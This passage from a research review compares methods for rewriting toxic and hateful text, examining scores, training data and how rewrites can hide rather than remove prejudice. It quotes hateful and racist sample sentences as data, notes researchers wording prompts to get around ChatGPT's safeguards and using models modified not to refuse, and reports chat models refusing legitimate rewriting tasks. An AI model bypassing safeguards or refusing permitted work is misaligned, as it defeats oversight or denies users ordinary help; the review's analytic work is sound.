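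MaRCo's advantage is much clearer in the human comparisons. For each pair of programs, three crowd workers compared rewrites of 75 examples from each validation set and each test set, and chose the less toxic one. They chose MaRCo's rewrite 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. MaRCo's advantage was larger on the two microaggression sets than on DynaHate. This is the best evidence that something it learned from overt abuse carried over to subtle offence.

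But the workers judged only toxicity and grammar, so a rewrite could win by dropping the writer's point. They even had to tolerate some of this to pass their qualification test. For "When I look at you, I don't see color", one option only reordered the sentence and the other was "When I look at you, I get distracted."

### A starting score of 0.272

Perspective scores run from 0 to 1, so an average of 0.272 means the classifier barely detected offence in the original remarks. Breitfeller and colleagues had already found low scores for individual remarks from the site. "For a female, you've got backbone" scored 0.12, and "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" scored 0.07. Even a perfect rewrite of the coffee remark could lower its score by no more than 0.07, while the score of a quote containing a swear word could fall much further even if its insinuation survived. The drop from 0.272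 to 0.141 therefore mostly measures the removal of whatever the classifier could recognise, and doesn't show that the offence was halved.

Group names are probably part of that. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recall in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's early tests found high toxicity scores for harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A rewriter may therefore lower the score by deleting a group's name, even if it leaves the hostility in place. Perspective and MaRCo's models both learned from Jigsaw comments, so they may well miss the same kinds of offence.

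The scores are also hard to compare with later ones, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring one collection of prompts with a newer version reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) advises caution when comparing scores between studies. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new rewrites on the scale that Hallinan and colleagues used.

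### What happened to the slights

The paper's example rewrites are more informative than the averages, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

| Original | MaRCo's rewrite | What became of the slight |
|---|---|---|
| "ugh exams suck", with a homophobic hashtag | "ugh exams suck" | Gone, with the complaint intact |
| "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton" | The same sentence, with "up" in place of "cotton" | Gone |
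| "Your brother is such a girl!" | "Your brother is such a great guy!" | Gone, but mockery has become praise |
| "I just don't like gays and that is my choice" | "I just don't like the idea and that is my choice" | Vaguer |
| "All these Orientals are the same." | "All of these things are the same." | Vaguer, and "things" could still mean the people |
| "There's so many black people around." | "There's so many people around." | Replaced by a complaint about crowds |
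| "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" | "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong" | Replaced by an unrelated claim |
| "Just talk like a white person" | "Just talk like a good person" | Replaced by a different slight |

In the cotton example, an ordinary word is offensive because it alludes to slavery. CondBERT and ParaGeDi both kept "cotton", while MaRCo found and replaced it. A fixed list of toxic words would be unlikely to include the word, and a list that did would also flag harmless phrases such as "cotton shirt".

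"Talk like a good person" is less convincing. Hallinan and colleagues say that this version removes the racial bias and preserves the non-toxic meaning. It no longer mentions race, but it still tells the listener that their way of speaking will hold them back, and it adds a moral judgement by suggesting that good people speak differently. A safer rewrite would keep only "You'll be fine!"

The sentence about living among black people is probably non-detoxifiable. MaRCo's output is harmless, but it turns the sentence into a complaint about crowds, which the writer never made. "I just don't like the idea" could still be offensive, because readers who saw it under an article about gay marriage would know which idea the writer meant.

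MaRCo changes a few words and copies the rest of the sentence. But a stereotype links a group to a claim about it. If MaRCo removes the group's name and keeps the rest, the sentence makes that claim about someone or something else. The similarity scores barely reflect this change because most of the words remain. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't isolate the non-toxic part of the meaning, and that separating it from the toxic part is difficult.

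Most of the edits in the table remove or replace a word for a group. The training may have carried over to veiled prejudice because open abuse names many of the same groups. This also suggests that MaRCo may struggle with slights that name no group. "But where are you from, originally?", one of Breitfeller and colleagues' examples, implies that someone is foreign, and swapping a single word would not remove the slight. MaRCo might also delete group names from harmless sentences. The experiments can't show how often it does so, because people had already marked every input as toxic, hateful or a microaggression.

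### Later methods

Later researchers looked for better ways to locate the offending words. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues identify the words that contributed most to a classifier's toxic label and replace them until the label changes to non-toxic. They report that this preserves the harmless content better than older methods, including MaRCo. XDetox (Lee and colleagues, 2024) also uses the contribution of individual words, both to find toxic passages and to rank possible rewrites. The approach suits text that a classifier recognises as toxic, but if the classifier labels the coffee remark harmless, there is no toxic label to explain or reverse.

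Other work casts doubt on how much a model can learn about subtle offence from overt examples. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs for being non-toxic and for staying close to the original. The paper reports that the rewriter handles implicit toxicity poorly, mainly because the training data contained too few implicit examples.

Prompted systems can tackle the loss of meaning more directly. In *AMEND*, Wang (2026) has a small prompted model write three versions of each sentence and rate them. The program rejects any version rated below 0.72 for keeping the meaning or 0.70 for fluency, then compares the rest, giving toxicity the most weight. The thresholds are meant to stop a rewriter from lowering its toxicity score just by changing the topic, as MaRCo did with the crowded neighbourhood. If the ratings were reliable, they would also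 rule out "such a great guy". However, Wang tested the system only on ParaDetox sentences that contained a term from a list of harmful words. An output counted as clean when no listed term remained, so "But where are you from, originally?" would be clean before any rewriting.

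## DetoxLLM and ParaDeHate: small rewriters taught by a prompted model

Researchers can also use a prompted model to train a smaller one, a method known as distillation. They prompt the first model to rewrite thousands of toxic texts, then fine-tune the smaller model on the results. The small model takes little compute to run, and its training is no longer limited to pairs that crowd workers wrote. Researchers can also train the same small model on different sets of pairs, which helps show how much of a rewriter's skill comes from its data.

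### How ChatGPT wrote the pairs for DetoxLLM

DetoxLLM, built by Khondaker and colleagues, warns users about non-detoxifiable texts. The researchers took at most 3,000 texts from each of ten labelled collections, which included comments from Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter, Fox News and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) then wrote a clean version of each toxic text and a toxic version of each clean one. The researchers worded their request to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked much of this work.

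Six toxicity classifiers, each trained on a different collection, filtered the results. A pair was kept only if at least one classifier flagged the toxic side and none flagged the clean side. This is looser than the ParaDetox filter, which required high confidence from a single classifier, but it still drops any veiled insult that all six classifiers miss. The team trained only on the 6,712 pairs that remained from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, and used the other seven collections to test the models on unfamiliar platforms.

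ChatGPT also explained in up to three sentences why each toxic text was toxic. The researchers fine-tuned BART, T5 (a similar model) and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on the pairs. Some of the fine-tuned models rewrote the text directly, while others wrote an explanation first. DetoxLLM uses the LLaMA-2 model that explains first.

Explaining first should in principle help most with implicit toxicity, because a model that has written "this implies that women are less qualified" has identified what to remove. But most of the ten sample explanations in the paper point to a swear word, a slur or an open insult. The main exception is for a Wikipedia comment that someone deserves "a good 'trout slapping'" instead of a humour award. ChatGPT noticed the sarcasm but also read the slap as a suggestion of physical harm, although trout slapping is a standing joke among Wikipedia editors.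 Its rewrite, "He really needs a little lesson instead of some silly award", sounds more threatening than the original.

The pairs that started from clean text can create a different problem by teaching a rewriter to delete criticism. One began as a neutral tweet announcing an Indian minister's reply in a parliamentary debate. ChatGPT made it toxic by adding that the reply was worthless and the minister incompetent. A rewriter trained on this pair learns to turn the toxic version back into the neutral one by removing all criticism of the minister. That would be a spurious edit, but ChatGPT labelled the two versions as having the same meaning.

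### The same models on different data

The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on the human-written ParaDetox pairs. This allows comparisons between the same model trained on different data, and between different models trained on the same data. The table shows results averaged over the seven unfamiliar collections, and separately for one of them, HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate-speech detectors. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

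| Model | Training pairs | Non-toxic | Similarity | J | Non-toxic, HateCheck | J, HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | ParaDetox | 67.9 | 82.2 | 50.3 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BART | ChatGPT's | 88.7 | 65.9 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | ParaDetox | 73.2 | 84.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | 27.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT's | 92.0 | 55.7 | 50.5 | 93.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT's, with explanations | 95.9 | 58.1 | 54.8 | 95.7 | 54.1 |
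| LLaMA-2 Chat | None (prompted) | 97.9 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 97.9 | 9.0 |

Training on ChatGPT's pairs instead of the ParaDetox pairs raised the share of non-toxic outputs by 21 points for BART and 19 for LLaMA-2. Switching from BART to the much larger LLaMA-2 raised it by only 5 points with the ParaDetox pairs and 3 with ChatGPT's. On HateCheck, the change of data raised the share by 49 points for BART and 61 for LLaMA-2. BART trained on the ParaDetox pairs left about three-quarters of the HateCheck sentences toxic, probably because many of them express hatred of a group without the swear words it had learned to remove.

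Models trained on ChatGPT's pairs also changed much more of the text. Similarity to the input fell by 16 points for BART and 29 for LLaMA-2. As a result, the LLaMA-2 trained on ParaDetox has the highest overall J, although the paper says the version with explanations scored better. Similarity doesn't measure whether the lost content was offensive or harmless, so the lower figures could reflect thorough detoxification, unnecessary edits or both.

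Model size matters more for the explanations. Having to explain first improved LLaMA-2 a little on every measure in the table. BART's non-toxicity hardly changed, but its similarity fell from 65.9 to 38.1, and T5's fell almost as far. A small model apparently struggles to explain an insult and rewrite it faithfully in one go.

These comparisons somewhat favour the models trained on ChatGPT's pairs, because the test texts came from the same process. One test collection, of conversations with chatbots, contained only 128 toxic messages but supplied 650 texts, so ChatGPT must have written the toxic side of most of its pairs. Judging by the percentages, the team also scored some models on 100 HateCheck sentences and others on about 90, though this matters little for gaps of 50 points. On the ParaDetox test set, the LLaMA-2 trained on ParaDetox does better instead, with a J of 78.2 compared with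 54.5 for the version with explanations.

Training on both kinds of data can also help. When the researchers continued training the ParaDetox BART on 1,000 of ChatGPT's pairs, its share of non-toxic outputs on the ParaDetox test rose from 90.2% to 93.4%, and its overlap with the human rewrites hardly changed.

### Why LLaMA-2 Chat looked so clean

The prompted LLaMA-2 Chat had the highest non-toxicity in the table and a J of only about 20:

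J = 0.9794 × 0.2048 × 0.9907 ≈ 0.199

The model often returned an apology, an explanation that it could not produce offensive language, or an offer to help with something else instead of a rewrite. Toxicity classifiers rate such replies as harmless and grammar classifiers rate them as fluent, so only the similarity factor shows that the original message is gone.

Khondaker and colleagues read the outputs and found that the chat models tended to answer toxic text instead of rewriting it when it was a question or sounded like part of a conversation. For example, a Wikipedia user complained that someone could add things to their user page while their own additions to that person's page vanished, and ended with an insult. LLaMA-2 Chat answered that it understood the user was upset. Vicuna, another small chat model, offered to help create "a more balanced user page". A third model, Alpaca, did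 attempt a rewrite, but it kept the complaint word for word and only replaced the insult, which gave "You're the problem, polite person."

Alpaca refused much less often than the other two, but only 49% of its outputs were non-toxic. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced refusals, but all three models' outputs still overlapped very little with the reference rewrites on the unfamiliar platforms. The examples helped more on ParaDetox, where LLaMA-2 Chat's overlap score rose from 23 to 43.

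The paper concludes that nobody should use instruction-tuned models for detoxification without further fine-tuning. That is reasonable advice for the three small 2023 models it tested. But ChatGPT was also an instruction-tuned model working from a prompt, and its rewrites were good enough to train the student models. The comparison didn't include ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether the students matched it.

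### The ToxiGen test

To test implicit hate directly, the team took GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups from ToxiGen's human-annotated test set and kept those rated above 3 out of 5 for toxicity. This avoids many of the problems with ToxiGen's original labels.

The researchers ran the ParaDetox BART and their own fine-tuned models on these statements, but not any of the prompted chat models. Two RoBERTa classifiers, one from the ParaDetox project and one fine-tuned on ToxiGen, then checked the outputs for toxicity. BERTScore compared the meaning of each output with that of its input.

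Both classifiers passed more outputs from the BART trained on ChatGPT's pairs than from the ParaDetox BART, and the LLaMA-2 with explanations did best. BERTScore remained high, so the model's outputs stayed close to the original text. Since the two BART models differ mainly in their training pairs, the result suggests that training on ChatGPT's rewrites helped with veiled prejudice, even though nobody had selected the training texts for it.

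This evidence still depends on classifiers. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen made such models only modestly better at recognising the hateful tweets in Latent Hatred, and the classifier from ParaDetox was trained on mostly open abuse. Either could pass a rewrite that kept the stereotype in different words. Without a score for the unedited statements, a high pass rate could also mean that the classifier failed to detect the insult in the first place. No human judge checked whether the rewrites had removed the implication, and Khondaker and colleagues warn that implicit toxicity can still get through.

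### Masked swear words

Many people disguise swear words by replacing or adding a character. The offence is still explicit to a human reader, but a model that has learned a vocabulary of rude words may not recognise the new spelling. Khondaker and colleagues wrote 15 short texts with disguised swear words and checked models' rewrites by hand. Two of the ParaDetox BART's rewrites were non-toxic and kept the meaning, compared with eight from the BART trained on ChatGPT's pairs and 12 from the LLaMA-2 with explanations.

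The ParaDetox model usually copied disguised words into its output. The other BART model recognized more of them but sometimes got their meaning wrong. It changed a comment that a place was awful into "This place is truly amazing". It also changed an order to delete a page and shut up into a request to delete the page and "turn off the computer". LLaMA-2 kept the complaint in the first comment, saying that the place was "quite unpleasant".

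One of the 15 texts also contains sarcasm, telling someone to "keep crying me a river", and ends with a disguised insult. The ParaDetox BART copied the text unchanged. The BART trained on ChatGPT's pairs wrote "Please stop making me feel like a river, my friend", which makes no sense. LLaMA-2 wrote "Please continue to express your emotions freely, my friend", turning mockery into an invitation. These last two models replaced the insult with "my friend" but lost the writer's meaning. A faithful version would be closer to "I don't feel sorry for you."

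LLaMA-2 also refused one text, apologizing like a chat assistant. It probably learned this from the training rewrites ChatGPT produced, because any refusal among them would pass all six toxicity classifiers.

A larger automatic test placed disguised words in 5,000 simple sentences such as "What a ...". The classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen rated 85% of the ParaDetox model's outputs as non-toxic, compared with 95% for the other BART model and 96% for LLaMA-2. These figures are less informative than the results on the 15 texts, because the classifier, like the rewriter, may fail to recognize the disguised words.

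### What human raters thought, and the warning system

Four fluent English speakers rated outputs for 200 texts from the ten collections, two per output. They used four grades for texts that could be detoxified, and the top two meant that the rewrite was non-toxic and kept the meaning. The share of outputs with those grades was 67.5% for the LLaMA-2 with explanations, 65.6% for the BART trained on ChatGPT's pairs and 40.6% for the ParaDetox BART.

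This is the paper's best evidence that the improvement comes mostly from the training data. The two BART models, trained on different data, are 25 points apart, while BART and LLaMA-2 are only 2 points apart when both learned from ChatGPT. The paper doesn't report separate ratings for implicit toxicity, so the 25-point gap may come mostly from better handling of open abuse.

Khondaker and colleagues kept non-detoxifiable texts in DetoxLLM's training data, whereas ParaDetox left them out. Their models therefore learned to write something harmless even when they couldn't keep the original meaning. For such texts, the raters found 55% less toxic output from DetoxLLM than from the ParaDetox model.

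A separate BERT model then compares the original with the rewrite and warns the user if the meaning has changed. The researchers trained this detector on labels from ChatGPT. They tested it on ParaDetox sentences paired with their human rewrites, and on sentences that ParaDetox workers had declined to rewrite, paired with outputs from the researchers' own model. The detector sorted 82.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.3% for a BERT trained on ordinary paraphrases.

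The test may be easier than it looks, because a detector could score well just by measuring how much the text had changed. People wrote the rewrites in the first group, usually changing a word or two, and a model that edits heavily wrote those in the second. The amount of change would be a poor guide for implicit toxicity, where a good rewrite may need new wording throughout and a bad one may change only the name of a group. Some of the labels are also doubtful, including the one on the tweet about the Indian minister.

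### ParaDeHate: 8,276 pairs of hate speech

DetoxLLM was trained on toxic text of all kinds. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) concentrated on hate speech, which the TextDetox competitions had largely avoided. They replaced all three groups of ParaDetox crowd workers with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. It rewrote each text, then judged whether the rewrite kept the original meaning and whether it was still toxic. They chose it over the larger GPT-4o because it refused less often, rewriting 16 of 20 trial sentences compared with 14 for GPT-4o.

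To test whether the model could replace human rewriters, the researchers first had it rewrite the toxic sentences from ParaDetox. They then fine-tuned one BART on the human rewrites and another on the model's rewrites.

| Training rewrites | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Overlap with its own reference rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

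Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model's data is as good as the human data. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.58 for the human version and 0.62 for the model's, which supports this conclusion if one accepts the usual score. But the loss in similarity is large, and nobody read the outputs to see what was lost. As in DetoxLLM, a small model trained on a prompted model's output wrote fluent, harmless sentences but kept less of the original.

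The example in the paper's prompts rewrites "Don't you have a brain?" as "Could you please consider a different perspective?", which replaces the insult with a polite request the writer never made. ParaDetox workers could decline to rewrite a very similar insult because it had no other content, but GPT-4o-mini had to produce something. A student model trained on many such pairs would learn to make over-polite rewrites.

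GPT-4o-mini also judged its own work. The researchers checked its judgements against a similarity model and a toxicity classifier. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity. Agreement was therefore lower on meaning, where the student also did less well.

ParaDeHate starts from 11,905 posts that people had labelled as hateful in four existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini at first failed to rewrite 4,103 of them, about a third, and a more detailed prompt recovered 474, which left 8,276 pairs. These figures account for every post, so no rewrites were removed separately for failing the checks on meaning or toxicity. Either GPT-4o-mini approved everything it had written, or the count of failures includes rejected rewrites as well as refusals.

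Yuan and colleagues accept the loss of these posts because ParaDetox workers also rejected many sentences. However, a second worker checked those rejections. GPT-4o-mini may refuse a post because it has nothing worth keeping, or only because it contains a slur. The missing posts could therefore include some with an argument that a rewriter should keep.

### What BART gained, and how much of the hate is implicit

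The researchers fine-tuned BART on 80% of ParaDeHate and tested it on 10%. The last column of the table is the product of the three averages, a rough J.

| Method | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own rewrites | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| BART trained on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
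| Delete | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Copy of the input | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The student, BART, almost matched its teacher on this measure. Without the training, BART mostly copied the hate speech, and only 32% of its outputs counted as non-toxic. ParaGeDi, the older paraphrasing program, removed as much toxicity as the trained BART but kept slightly less of the meaning and wrote less fluently.

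The table has no BART trained on ParaDetox, so we can't tell whether BART improved because ParaDeHate's pairs contained hate speech or because it was trained on thousands of detoxified sentences of any kind. DetoxLLM's results on HateCheck suggest that the content of the pairs matters a great deal.

Yuan and colleagues also don't count how much of the hate is implicit. In the row for copying, the classifier rated 31% of the unedited hate posts as non-toxic, but only 2% of the unedited ParaDetox sentences. Some of the 31% are probably implicit hate, though others may be posts that the original annotators labelled wrongly. The ParaDetox figure is lower partly because the ParaDetox team chose only sentences that a classifier had already marked as toxic.

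After Delete, the word-list baseline, had removed the listed words, the classifier still labelled 35% of the posts toxic. Those posts contain hostility that a list of swear words doesn't cover, though it may still be open, as in a statement that a group should leave the country. ParaDeHate therefore goes further beyond profanity than ParaDetox does, and perhaps up to a third of it is veiled. It can't replace a test set like Latent Hatred, in which people wrote down what each post implied.

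### Real insults with model-written rewrites

English has far more detoxification data than other languages, and translation doesn't easily fill the gap. Khondaker and colleagues translated 1,000 of their pairs of toxic and detoxified text into eight languages and back. A classifier then rated only 22% of the toxic texts as still toxic after translation through Amharic, and 60% after Hindi. Translation had often removed the offence, so each language needs its own toxic text.

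In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models a few examples and had them rewrite German, French, Spanish and Russian comments that people had labelled as toxic. A program removed refusals and any rewrite that hadn't at least halved the comment's toxicity, as scored by a classifier. It then ranked the remaining rewrites by non-toxicity and similarity to the original, and kept the best. The resulting dataset has 16,000 pairs of comments and rewrites, 4,000 in each language.

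The human-written data has only 400 training pairs per language, so for a fair comparison the team trained ten mT0 models on separate batches of 400 synthetic pairs and averaged their results. These models did better than one trained on the human pairs. Models trained on SynthDetoxM also beat every prompted model in the comparison. In an earlier English experiment by the same group, synthetic data matched human data on automatic scores and did better with human judges.

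The advantage in SynthDetoxM may come partly from the scoring. The team chose its training rewrites using the same kinds of toxicity and similarity scores that it later used to grade the trained models. This favours models trained on the synthetic data over models trained on rewrites by crowd workers, who never saw those scores.

SynthDetoxM is also less useful for implicit toxicity than its size suggests. The researchers used Perspective API to find the toxic parts of long comments and dropped sentences without any. This would have removed any sarcastic sentence that Perspective missed, even if it was the most hurtful part of the comment. Some of the paper's sample rewrites only soften an insult. The German example changes a coarser version of "How stupid do you have to be?" to "How confused do you have to be?", which still mocks the reader. A Russian example replaces a crude insult with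 "you are wrong", which is a new claim.

### When a model writes the insults too

Relying on real toxic comments limits how much data researchers can collect. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, started with clean sentences instead and had several open models, modified so that they wouldn't refuse, write toxic versions. They then trained BART to turn the toxic versions back into the clean ones, and tested it on real ParaDetox sentences.

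BART reached a J of 0.481 when trained on the human-written toxic sentences. Trained on synthetic versions made from the clean half of ParaDetox, it reached between 0.428 and 0.459. With versions made from negative film reviews, it reached 0.322 to 0.362, up to a third lower than with the human-written sentences. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of outputs and chose the one from the BART trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the decisions that weren't ties.

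Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the synthetic data. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. The models also overused certain words. In one set generated by Qwen3, a Chinese open model, a single swear word appeared 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. A rewriter trained on such text gets few examples of the variety it will have to handle online.

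Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review sets contained more distinct insults than most of the sets made from ParaDetox but gave much worse results. Most of their loss was in similarity, which suggests that adding abuse to an already negative review often changed what it meant. Film reviews also differ from the social media comments in the test. The sets made from ParaDetox lost only 5% to 11%, so model-written insults are a usable but weaker substitute for real ones.

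DetoxLLM's training data shares some of this weakness. Only about 11% of the texts in its Wikipedia source and 18% in its Reddit source were originally toxic. If texts were picked at random regardless of label, ChatGPT wrote the toxic side of most pairs from those two sites. Human raters still clearly preferred the BART model trained on this data to the one trained on ParaDetox, perhaps because it learned from ChatGPT's pairs to rephrase whole sentences as well as replace insults.

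Pletenev and colleagues asked their models for profanity, so their experiment can't show whether a model's sarcasm or insinuation would be equally repetitive. ToxiGen shows that a model can produce large amounts of veiled hate, but its statements are all about 13 minority groups and contain little of the everyday sarcasm one colleague might use on another. Real veiled insults paired with model-written rewrites look like better training data. Nobody in these experiments built such a set and had people check that the implication was gone.

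## GPT-4o and DeepSeek on implicit hate: lower scores and remaining harm

DetoxLLM and ParaDeHate mixed implicit hate with open abuse, so their results can't show how well a model handles implicit hate alone. The preprint *Can large language models effectively reshape online implicit hate speech?* focuses on implicit hate and on prompted models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek. According to its abstract, the models cut toxicity scores by 86.2% to 90.57% while keeping the rewrites close in meaning to the originals. But the preprint concludes that the models didn't fully detoxify the text, because they often replaced one harm with a more covert one.

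### What an 86% fall means

The figures apply to topics such as "threatening" and "inferiority", so results on other topics, perhaps including irony, may be worse. The posts may come from Latent Hatred, which has categories with nearly the same names, but the abstract doesn't name a dataset, give the prompts or mention human raters.

The evaluation used a predictive model to measure what the abstract calls the external effect of the rewriting, and a second framework to look for covert harm along four dimensions. Going by their names, "group-specific harm" means damage to a particular group, and "implicit emotional expression" means contempt or hostility that the writer doesn't state. "Linguistic obfuscation and extremity" seems to combine unclear wording with extreme claims, while "bias and implication in social interaction" seems to cover what a remark suggests about how people should treat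 each other. A text can change a lot on one dimension and hardly at all on another. For example, a rewrite could lose its angry tone and still imply that a group is inferior.

A fall of 86% is far larger than MaRCo's 48% on the microaggression quotes, though the posts were different and the classifier may have been too. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting score. A fall of 86.2% takes a post from 0.50 to 0.07. A veiled remark can easily start at 0.10, and the same percentage then takes it to 0.014, a change of less than 0.09.

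The preprint reports a similarity score (BERTScore F1) of 82% to 85%. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and F1 combines how much of each text has a match in the other. With the usual English settings, even unrelated sentences can score above 80% unless researchers rescale the results. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) measured 91% without rescaling for rewrites that changed only marked words, and 86% for rewrites that could change the whole sentence. If the preprint didn't rescale either, its models probably rewrote most of each post, and its scores are weak evidence that they kept the writer's point.

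The prompt can also affect what survives the rewrite. *Abusive text transformation using LLMs* (2025) prompted GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models to turn each abusive tweet into "a more polite and respectful tweet" with the same overall meaning. This kind of instruction encourages over-polite rewrites. Common phrases from Llama 3, one of the smaller models, included "finding common ground" and "take step improve" (the researchers had removed short words such as "to"), which sound more like customer feedback than an angry tweet. The study compared the texts by sentiment and semantic similarity, neither of which can show whether an insult to a group is still there.

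### Vague references, hidden emotions and logical gaps

The preprint lists three strategies through which covert harm can appear in a rewrite: vague references, hidden emotions and added gaps in the logic. This invented remark about a company illustrates them: "Ever since they hired people from the valley, nothing gets finished here. What a surprise."

| Strategy | Possible rewrite | What the reader can still infer |
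|---|---|---|
| Vague reference | "Ever since they hired certain people, nothing gets finished here." | Colleagues know who "certain people" are |
| Hidden emotion | "Output has fallen since people from the valley joined, which is worth noting." | The newcomers are to blame, and the claim now sounds like a neutral observation |
| Logical gap | "The company recently hired people from the valley. Customers should expect delays." | People from the valley are slow, which is the only way to connect the two sentences |

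All three versions drop the sneer at the end, so a classifier would probably score them lower than the original. The first also no longer names a group, which could lower its score further. But all three still blame the newcomers for the company's problems. "Nothing gets finished here any more" would remove that insinuation by keeping the complaint about the company without mentioning who joined it.

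The second version could do more harm than the original. A reader can dismiss a sneer as one person's bad temper, but may take a calm statement about output as fact. A moderator would also find the calm version harder to justify removing.

These strategies are sometimes appropriate. A vague reference can protect someone's privacy, and users often want a calmer tone. The strategies become covert harm only when readers can still work out the insult, so checking a rewrite requires knowing what the original implied.

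### GPT-3.5's better result in 2023

Agarwal, Chen and Sastry (2023), in *HateRephrase*, judged prompted models much more favourably. They used 3,027 hateful posts, each paired with a milder version in which a person had changed only the most hateful phrases. Their examples are mostly open attacks on Islam and Muslims. The task was also easier than detoxification, because a model that couldn't make a post harmless without changing its meaning only had to make it less hateful.

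The researchers tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna with four prompts. The simplest was an instruction to change only the hateful parts of the text and keep the meaning. The second added a definition of hate speech, and the third gave three worked examples instead. The fourth added to each example a short explanation of which words needed changing, but included an instruction for the model to write its own answer "without giving any thought". For comparison, they ran the BART model trained on ParaDetox.

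Two people then rated 30 outputs from each of four sources, without knowing which source had produced them. They scored each output from 1 to 5 on how much it reduced the hate and how relevant it was to the original, and their agreement was good (kappa of 0.71). The table combines their ratings with automatic scores for the whole dataset. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 Chat received the prompt with worked examples.

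| Source | Fall in Perspective score | Similarity to the human rewrite | Hate reduction, rated by people | Relevance, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 4.47 | 4.60 |
| Human rewrites | | | 3.50 | 4.30 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.25 | 0.77 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 0.53 | 0.11 | 1.46 | 2.90 |

GPT-3.5 beat both the profanity-trained rewriter and the human rewrites. Thirty outputs is a small sample, but a two-point gap on a five-point scale is hard to attribute to chance. BART's weakness shows in one example, a post about "the islamic menace" in which it changed only "menace" to "threat".

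Automatic scores alone can be a poor guide to choosing a model. LLaMA-2 Chat had the largest fall in Perspective score but the worst human rating for reducing hate. Its very low similarity suggests that many outputs weren't rewrites, which fits the apologies and offers of help it produced in the DetoxLLM tests. The raters may have marked such replies as failures.

### When the hate becomes harder to see

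Some of the rewrites in the 2023 study already show the pattern the later preprint describes. Vicuna changed the post about a menace to the vague "The western society is facing a threat from a certain group of people". Another post called Islam a cult, linked it to violence and child abuse, and said the country should not accept it. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 ended its version with "There are concerns about its acceptance in our country." This replaces the writer's hostility with concerns and doesn't state whose they are, but the idea of keeping Muslims out remains.

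The worked examples may have encouraged the models to reduce the hate but keep the insinuation. One example began with a post asking why people who love Sharia law don't "go off and live in a Muslim country". Its sample rewrite, "why do not they live in another country?", no longer mentions a Muslim country but still implies that Muslims should leave. Another sample rewrite says that "we let in some muslims who commit crimes".

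A model can recognise an insult and still repeat it in its rewrite. Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to identify the hateful parts of the post about a cult. It correctly explained that the first sentence denied Islam's legitimacy as a religion. Its rewrite then began "Islam looks like a group more than like a religion", which denies the same thing in milder words. The researchers present this case as evidence that the model understands the task, and it does show that the model understood the original post. The denial may have survived because the model was told to change only the hateful parts and preserve the meaning, which in this case was itself hateful.

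Freer rewriting caused a different error. Given only the task description, GPT-3.5 turned the same post into four sentences and added that "we should strive for understanding and acceptance in our multicultural society". That is a reply to the writer, and a platform that offered it as a rewrite would attribute the opposite opinion to them. The post may be non-detoxifiable, since little of it remains without its hostility to Islam.

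Agarwal and colleagues counted a rewrite as a failure if its Perspective score fell by less than 0.2. Among the failures they list, GPT-3.5 changed a claim that Islam leads only to death to say that it "does not lead to anything positive". LLaMA-2 Chat made the same post worse by calling Islam "nothing but a death cult". For a post claiming that Muslims conceived the slave trade, BART replaced "Muslims" with "Islam", and GPT-3.5 wrote that Muslims "contributed to the history of the slave trade".

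This definition identifies only the failures that Perspective detects. A rewrite that hides the hate well enough to lower the score by 0.2 counts as a success. The definition would work even less well on implicit hate, because a score that starts at 0.15 can't fall by 0.2, so even a perfect rewrite would count as a failure.

So a rewriter can improve its score by turning explicit hate into implicit hate. Models can also do this on request. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used one to reword openly hateful tweets as implicit ones for testing hate detectors, and people judged that over a third kept the hateful meaning. The same thing could happen by accident in training data. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini both write and check the rewrites in ParaDeHate, so the student model would have been trained to treat any hidden hate that GPT-4o-mini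 missed as a correct answer.

### Why small edits leave more behind

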